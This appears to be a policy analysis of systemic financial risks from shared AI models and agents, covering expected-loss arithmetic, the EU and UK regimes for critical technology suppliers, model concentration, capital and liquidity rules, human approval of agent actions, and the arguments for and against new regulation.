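An increase of 0.5 percentage points in the yearly probability of a banking crisis would be very hard to detect. If the probability rose from 4.5% to 5%, a country would have a crisis about every 20 years instead of every 22. Even if crises in different countries were unrelated, economists would need about 14,000 years of national records with AI and as many without it to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence. That is equivalent to 100 countries for 140 years in each group.

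The uncertainty about catastrophes is far greater. For a loss of ten years' GDP, a yearly risk of one in fifty gives an expected cost of 20% of GDP a year, far more than any gain in the table. A yearly risk of one in ten thousand gives 0.1%, less than any of the gains. The record since 1987 fits both risks, so if an analyst puts a single number into the formula, the answer depends mostly on which number they chose.

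Averages are also a poor guide to rare, severe losses. A bank that makes 10,000 small loans can expect its losses to be close to the average, but the world has only one economy, so a severe loss to it would not be averaged out. Most people would rather pay 1% of their income for insurance than face a one-in-fifty chance of losing half of it, although the expected loss is the same. The Basel Committee notes that a cautious society would likewise pay more than the expected loss to avoid a banking crisis.

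If a loss would be irreversible, waiting can be valuable because it gives people time to learn, provided they use that time to run tests. Suppose a country could delay a risky kind of delegation for five years, giving up 0.3% of GDP each year, or 1.5% of a year's GDP in total. If delegating now has a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss worth ten years' GDP, and the delay would reveal the danger in time, waiting avoids an expected loss of 10% of a year's GDP. If the chance is 0.1%, waiting avoids an expected loss of only 1%, which is less than the 1.5% it costs.

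None of this arithmetic works for relative disempowerment, because GDP could grow quickly while people lost control of the economy. People would have to decide how much control is worth to them, and they can't work that out by adding up output.

### Who gains and who pays

Even if the total gain exceeded the total expected loss, the people who gain might not be the people who bear the loss. Suppose a bank earns an extra $100 million a year by running its trading on the same model as its rivals, and this adds 0.001 percentage points to the yearly probability of a crisis. In a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the United States', a crisis that took 60% of GDP would cost $18 trillion. The bank's choice therefore adds $180 million a year to the economy's expected losses.

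Society loses $80 million on balance, but the bank still comes out ahead because it pays only a small part of the $180 million. Its shareholders can lose no more than their investment, while taxpayers may have to fund a rescue and people who never used the bank may lose their jobs. Cecchetti and colleagues want AI providers and users to bear an appropriate share of the risk.

If the loss were permanent, most of the people who bore it would not have been born when the bank made its choice.

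### Why better diagnosis does not justify riskier banking

A risk from AI should be weighed only against the benefits that require taking it, not against everything AI does well. A hospital can use AI to find tumors whether or not banks let AI agents manage their cash, so the lives that AI saves in hospitals are no reason to accept the financial risk.

The same is true within finance. Suppose AI raises GDP by 3%, with 0.3 percentage points of that coming from letting agents built on a few shared models run trading and bank payments, and that banks could keep 0.25 of those 0.3 points while using more independent models and keeping trained staff ready to take over. The riskier arrangement then gains only 0.05% of GDP a year over the safer one. If it also raised the yearly probability of a crisis costing 60% of GDP by about 0.08 percentage points, the expected loss would cancel that gain. For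 a crisis costing ten years' GDP, an increase of 1 in 20,000 in the yearly probability would be enough.

The separation is not perfect, because hospitals and banks increasingly rely on the same general-purpose models. Banks' payments help fund the development of those models, so strict limits on banks could delay the next generation or make it more expensive for hospitals. The calculation should include these effects, but they are likely to be small compared with the total medical benefit.

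The benefits of AI are harder to separate from the risk of gradual disempowerment, because that risk comes from the combined effect of replacing people with AI in many places where doing so is useful. A hospital that replaces its radiologists with AI adds to the risk even if its patients get better care, while one that uses AI to help its radiologists adds little.

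## Policies that limit dependence on shared AI

A bank that profits from using the same trading model as its rivals has little reason to switch, even if its choice costs the rest of the economy more than the bank gains. Governments could change this by supervising suppliers, charging for the use of shared models, requiring bigger financial cushions or reserving some decisions for people. Most rules in force in December 2026 are meant to keep suppliers running, and hardly any deal with the danger that a model runs without interruption but gives every bank the same bad answer.

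### Supervising the suppliers

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has given European financial supervisors direct authority over the technology suppliers that finance depends on most. Before that, they had little direct authority over a bank's cloud provider and relied on the bank to oversee it. Supervisors now name these critical suppliers, and can demand information from them, inspect their offices and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate can face a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why, but as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to stop using the supplier.

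The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the country's financial stability. The Bank of England and two other regulators can gather information from these suppliers and enforce rules written for them, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* adds that the suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The Treasury named four cloud providers in July 2026. It named five more companies on November 17, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

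| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Rules began | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Companies designated | 19 (as of July 2026) | 9 |
| Cloud providers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and others | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, London Stock Exchange Group, FIS and others | Bloomberg, BlackRock, Broadridge |
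| Payment technology | No specialist | Bottomline, Form3 |
| Companies that mainly develop AI models | None | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore on neither list, although many finance firms use their models. Google and Microsoft also develop models, but Wraight notes that UK oversight covers only specific systemic services, not a company's entire operations. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate AI and cloud providers. The committee welcomed the first four names but said the government might later need to add specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

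CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, is on neither list. Supervisors list suppliers based on how much the financial sector depends on them, but before a failure it is easy to underestimate dependence on a security program that runs in the background on every machine.

The most interesting UK designation is BlackRock's, because it covers the company's Aladdin platform, as Boursorama's *Le Royaume-Uni désigne la plateforme Aladdin de BlackRock et Bloomberg* reports. Many investors use Aladdin to manage their portfolios and measure their risks. If it understated a risk for all of them, they might all take too much of it. But the regime is about resilience, so it is much better suited to checking that Aladdin stays online than to checking whether its users are all making the same mistake.

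Cecchetti and colleagues similarly complain that DORA covers critical technology suppliers only for cloud computing and does not consider the systemic risks those suppliers create. On the first point, they read DORA too narrowly. It covers digital and data services in general, and the EU's list of critical suppliers includes data companies and telephone networks, so supervisors could probably designate an AI developer without a new law. The second criticism is fair, because a model can run without interruption and still mislead everyone who uses it.

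Supplier oversight costs fairly little compared with a long outage, and regulators expect to designate few companies. There is little evidence yet on how well it works, and a year without a big outage would be weak evidence because such outages are rare. Banks might treat designation as a seal of approval and move even more of their business to the designated companies. UK rules try to prevent this by forbidding suppliers to advertise their designation as an endorsement.

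### Measuring and limiting shared models

A regulator that wants banks to use more varied models first needs to know which ones they use. The IMF recommended in July 2026 that regulators develop better tools to monitor common AI exposures, according to Business Today. EU supervisors already have some of this information because DORA requires financial firms to report a register of their technology contracts. But supervisors cannot tell from a contract with an AI company whether the bank uses the model to write emails or to approve loans. No major regulator appears to collect data on what share of trades, loans or payments each model decides.

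Such a map would also go out of date quickly. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), draft guidance for financial firms, warns that suppliers may change the model inside a product without adequate notice. Two banks that bought different products in January could be running the same model by June without knowing it.

Even a perfect map could mislead. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal companies. Suppose that banks using the same model make identical errors, that every model's errors have a variance of 1, and that the correlation between models is 0.42, as in one of the earlier tests. If the banks divide themselves equally among the models, the earlier formula for shared errors gives these results:

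| Number of models | Concentration index | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

Moving from one model to ten removes about half of the problem, but a regulator who watched only the index would think it had removed 90%. Most of the gain comes from the first few models, so persuading banks to use three or four might be worthwhile, but pushing for dozens probably would not be.

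Regulators could send every large bank the same few hundred invented loan applications or market events, including some with misleading information, and count how often the banks' AI systems make the same mistake. This test would detect similarities caused by shared data and similar training as well as by a shared supplier. Regulators would need to write new cases each time, because banks could otherwise tune their systems to pass.

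The next step would be to limit the use of shared models or charge for it. One precedent is the extra capital that the world's most systemically important banks must hold, which starts at 1% of their risk-weighted assets and rises to 3.5%. A charge on shared models would rise with the proportion of similar decisions across the industry that the same model makes. In the earlier example, where a bank gains $100 million a year from a shared model but adds $180 million to the economy's expected losses, a charge of $180 million a year would make the bank switch.

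No major regulator appears to have proposed such a charge, and there are good reasons to hesitate. The $180 million figure was only an illustration, because nobody can measure how much one bank's choice adds to the probability of a crisis. A charge based on supplier names would also be easy to avoid, because a bank could switch to a differently branded product built on the same model. A charge based on shared mistakes would be harder to avoid, but setting it sensibly would take years of test results.

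### Capital, liquidity and making suppliers pay

A bank with more capital can survive larger losses whatever causes them, which is a big advantage when nobody knows which fault to expect. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore suggest recalibrating banks' capital and liquidity requirements as AI spreads.

Banks must hold capital for operational risk, which covers losses from failed systems, fraud and cyberattacks. Under the international rules, the amount depends mainly on the size of a bank's business and, in some countries, on its losses over the previous ten years. A bank that handed its payments to the same AI agent as all its rivals would not have to hold more capital until something went wrong. Supervisors can already correct this for a single bank by raising its requirement if they think its use of AI is imprudent. They could do so quickly because it needs no new law, but they would have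 to understand the bank's AI.

Liquidity rules require large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and the rules assume customers would withdraw 20% of them in a crisis. The bank needs $20 billion in liquid assets. If AI agents made withdrawals of 50% realistic, it would need $50 billion. If liquid assets earn one percentage point less than loans, holding the extra $30 billion would cost the bank $300 million a year, and its borrowers would probably pay some of that through higher interest rates.

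Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter of its deposits in a day, which supports assuming larger withdrawals even without AI agents. But a larger reserve of liquid assets helps only if the bank can turn it into cash within hours. Neither capital nor liquidity would keep payments moving if the bank's software stopped working.

Cecchetti and colleagues also suggest labels that state when and how financial products use AI. Labels might make savers less trusting, but a label that disclosed only that a fund uses AI would soon appear on almost every product. In the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 86% of the 196 responding firms already used AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A label that named the model and the decisions it makes would be more useful, mostly to supervisors and researchers.

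They also propose "skin in the game", meaning that AI suppliers would bear some of the losses their products cause. This would give suppliers a stronger reason to test updates and warn customers about weaknesses. Mortgage borrowers and hedge fund managers already put their own money at risk in a similar way. Separately, banks that use AI would have to show that they are sophisticated enough to understand it, much as bank managers must show that they are fit for their jobs.

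Liability works best for losses a supplier can afford. A company that could pay $100 billion would cover only about 0.6% of an $18 trillion crisis. If it bought insurance, the risk might move to a few insurers, and Cecchetti and colleagues warn that this could create a new concentration of risk. They add that the law would first have to be much clearer about who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

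Responsibility for shared AI is hard to assign because no single company has all the relevant knowledge. An AI developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it. A software company may adapt the model without fully understanding it, and the bank knows its own business but may never hear about the model's weaknesses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should keep the bank primarily responsible but also regulate the other companies in the chain, according to what each knows and can prevent. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal would put more duties on companies like Microsoft, so the funding is not an obvious reason to dismiss it.

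These proposals are still at an early stage. Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their report as scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which can issue warnings and recommendations but can't make binding rules. They accept that supplier concentration and the use of similar models may require fundamental changes beyond the current rules for banks, which weakens their view that adjusting existing rules will probably be enough.

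### Keeping some decisions with people

The EU's AI Act comes closest to limiting AI by function in law. It classifies software as high-risk if it assesses an individual's creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance, but exempts fraud detection. Its duties for these high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

From then on, suppliers of credit-scoring AI will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders will have to assign trained staff who can override it, and consider its effect on people's rights before using it. A rejected applicant will be able to ask for an explanation of the AI's role in the decision.

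The Act does not require a person to decide each loan. An earlier EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer. It generally restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, except in cases such as when the person consents or a contract makes automation necessary. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

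These laws protect individuals but would do little to prevent a common shock. Every lender in Europe could use the same credit-scoring model, comply fully with the AI Act and still make the same mistake about the same borrowers. The credit-scoring duties also don't apply to loans to companies, share trading or managing a bank's cash, where an error could spread fastest.

The Act covers software that decides who is eligible for public benefits, but it might not have prevented Robodebt, because its definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A government could do the same damage with a spreadsheet formula, and the Act's rules on high-risk AI would probably not apply.

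A narrower way to keep people involved is to require human approval for an AI agent's most dangerous actions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) recommends this in its final guidance, published on October 15, 2026. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. This could stop a large irreversible transfer, but it would take some staff time.

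Nobody seems to have proposed a complete list of economic decisions that AI must never make. Such a list would be easy to write but hard to enforce, since managers could approve whatever the software suggested. Reed and colleagues point out the same problem with rules that hold people responsible because they are assumed to be in control.

### The dispute over waiting to see

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused UK regulators of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. Besides supplier designations, it wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests designed around AI. While ordinary stress tests check whether banks would survive a recession or a market crash, an AI test might examine what they would do if their main model gave bad advice during the crash or stopped working.

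The Bank rejected the accusation. In a letter the committee published in April, Breeden said the Bank was already running scenario analysis and simulations, focusing on herding that could deepen a market fall. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was partly satisfied with the Bank but "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", which had not yet designated any suppliers.

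Hillier had a strong case against the Treasury. Parliament created the power to designate suppliers in 2023 and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but the first designations came 18 months later. The Treasury made its first decisions in 2026, as it had said it expected to.

The dispute with the Bank of England is more evenly balanced. The Bank was simulating how AI traders behave, so it was unfair to describe its whole approach as "wait-and-see". Its Financial Policy Committee also judged in April that firms had not yet used advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, which is a reasonable argument for not rushing. However, these simulations can't show whether a particular bank could make its payments without AI, which requires testing the bank itself.

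The Bank of England has already shown how to run a test that includes the reactions of many firms. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same market shock, then showed them some of the combined effects and asked again. The results, published in November 2024, showed that some investors expected to borrow from banks that did not plan to lend to them.

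An AI version of the exercise could reveal similar contradictions. Suppose each of 40 banks planned to sell $2 billion of government bonds if its AI supplier failed. Each plan looks harmless on its own, but together the banks would sell $80 billion, perhaps far more than the market could absorb that day. The Bank could then repeat the exercise with a scenario in which several models treat a false news story as true.

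That earlier exercise took about 17 months from launch to final report. The Financial Policy Committee warned that the risks from AI could rise quickly, so a test that begins only after AI has become a systemic risk could produce results too late. Starting early mainly requires staff time at the Bank and the firms, which is a small burden compared with higher capital requirements for every bank.

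The IMF has also encouraged regular stress tests of AI systems and plans for keeping firms running when AI fails, according to Business Today. It would rather make the financial system more resilient than slow the adoption of AI. In its July 2026 stability report, the Bank of England similarly asked firms to make sure that critical services could continue without outside AI systems, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Accelerate the Next Financial Crisis, Bank of England Warns*.

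### Guidance that firms can ignore

The FSB's guidance is the broadest international attempt to influence how financial firms use AI. The June draft contained 12 sound practices on matters such as the board's responsibilities, data quality, testing and human oversight. The last one, which deals most directly with dependence, is for firms to keep track of the AI suppliers they rely on, including their suppliers' suppliers. For important uses, firms should also have an exit plan, such as switching to another supplier or doing the work by hand.

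The draft's advice on suppliers that keep their models secret is also sensible. A bank that cannot get enough information should do more of its own testing, limit the model to less important work or supervise it more closely. If none of this reduces the risk enough, the bank may decide not to use the model.

The weakness is that each firm manages only its own supplier concentration and can't see how many rivals have chosen the same emergency supplier. The FSB draft mentions that common models could make firms behave alike, and suggests joint exercises with suppliers. But no bank can work out from its own records how similar its decisions are to its rivals' decisions.

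The final version, published in October, drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or instructions. A bank might therefore need to retest an agent after connecting it to a new payment system.

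All 12 practices are voluntary. When the FSB (2026) published the draft, it said that it did not intend them as an international standard and had not written them for the recent risks from frontier AI models, though some would help with those too. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, partly addressed this gap in an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. The letter cannot force an AI company to delay a release, but it called on authorities to support the safe release of new models and on financial firms to make sure their critical suppliers were resilient (FSB, 2026).

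US bank regulators have long issued guidance on models. In 2011 they told banks to keep an inventory of their models, monitor their performance and have independent staff challenge them. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026 with a shorter version that gives banks more flexibility. The new version covers traditional statistical models and older kinds of AI, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly. It therefore applies to a model that scores a bank's loans but not to an agent that moves the bank's cash, though general duties to run a bank safely still cover both.

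### The case against new rules

Opponents of new rules argue that existing law covers most of the danger. A bank is responsible for its losses, its treatment of customers and its choice of suppliers, whether or not it uses AI. Since 1962, US regulators have had the power to examine companies that perform services for banks. In the UK, principles on model risk that cover AI have applied since 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate their capital.

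Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that his priority was to make full use of the regulator's existing powers, according to Legal 500. The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to serious AI failures and near misses. This could be one of the most useful measures, because reports of near misses might reveal a shared fault before it caused a disaster.

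Existing law is good at holding each bank accountable for its own mistakes, but much less good at dealing with the risk that arises when many responsible banks make the same choice. The gap in the US guidance also weakens the claim that regulators' existing rules cover AI agents, at least in the world's largest economy.

A second objection is that variety can make things worse. Suppose half of all banks switch from the best model to a weaker one whose errors have a correlation of 0.42 with the first. If the weaker model's errors have a variance of *v*, compared with 1 for the best model, the variance of the average error across all the banks is

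¼ × (1 + *v* + 2 × 0.42 × √*v*)

This is below 1 as long as *v* is less than about 1.86. Variety therefore reduces the shared error even if the second model is noticeably worse, but not if its errors have twice the variance. The customers of banks that switched would also get worse decisions every day in return for protection against a rare event. A rule that encouraged banks to choose among several good models could therefore be worthwhile, but forcing them onto poor models would be a mistake.

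New rules can also increase concentration. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a supplier with $10 billion in revenue will hardly notice, but one with $20 million may leave the market. Banks would then have fewer suppliers to choose from. This is a good reason to apply the strictest rules only to the largest suppliers, as the EU and UK regimes already try to do.

The financial industry's main worry is that voluntary guidance will become binding. The GFMA (2026), a trade body for large banks and other financial firms, asked the FSB not to let the FSB's practices and case studies become prescriptive rules. The GFMA has an interest in lighter regulation, but it is right that detailed rules about AI go out of date quickly. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 would not cover most of what AI agents can do now.

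Slow adoption also carries risks. The FSB warns in its final guidance that firms that avoid AI may become less able to detect and manage cyber threats. The FCA puts the cost of financial crime in the UK at about £15 billion a year. If better AI could prevent a tenth of that, a two-year delay would cost £3 billion. This is a strong argument against rules that delay fraud detection, where AI already works well, but a weak one against asking banks to keep a working fallback or to reveal which models make their decisions, since neither has to cause such a delay.

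### Which risks the policies reach

| Policy | Danger it reduces | Status in December 2026 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier oversight | Outages at cloud, data and payment companies | In force in the EU and UK | Specialist AI developers, and bad answers from systems that still work |
| Data on which models make decisions | Shared errors that nobody has noticed | Recommended, but no major regulator appears to collect it | Similar errors from different models, unless regulators test for them |
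| A charge on shared models | Shared errors | An idea with no major regulator behind it | Anything it cannot measure |
| More capital and liquidity | Bank failures and runs | Proposed for AI | Payments that stop because software has failed |
| Supplier liability | Careless testing and updates | Proposed | Losses too large for any company to pay |
| EU duties for credit scoring | Unfair or careless decisions about individuals | Start in December 2027 | Trading, company loans and cash management |
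| Human approval of risky actions | Payments that nobody can reverse | Voluntary FSB guidance | Many small actions that add up |
| AI stress tests | Plans that fail when every firm uses them | The Bank of England is running simulations | Scenarios that nobody thought to include |

Policy is best developed for outages, the easiest failures to notice, while almost none specifically addresses correlated errors. Collecting data on which models make which decisions would be an inexpensive first step, and without it any limits or charges would be based on guesswork.

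The second large gap is in the oversight of AI developers. A bank supervisor can ask a cloud provider how it would recover from a power failure, but usually has no direct authority to ask an AI developer how it tested last week's update for mistakes in lending. The EU and UK could reduce this gap by designating the most widely used developers for direct oversight, though supervisors would still need staff who could understand the developers' answers. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that countries share the cost, and that supervisors ideally build their own AI systems to avoid depending on the companies they oversee.

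National rules also don't cover how a shared model is used abroad. Designation gives UK regulators authority over the services a supplier provides to UK finance, but firms in New York and Singapore may be trading with the same model. Even if the UK required all its banks to have a fallback, it could still suffer if foreign funds using a shared model dumped UK government bonds. Regulators therefore need a coherent global approach. Bloomberg, one of the companies the UK designated in November, has called for one, which would save it from having to satisfy several regulators separately.

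The slow loss of human control gets the least attention. Exit plans that include doing the work by hand help a little, because a bank then has to keep some people who know how to do it. But none of these policies limits how much of the economy can run without people, or requires anyone to measure how much already does.
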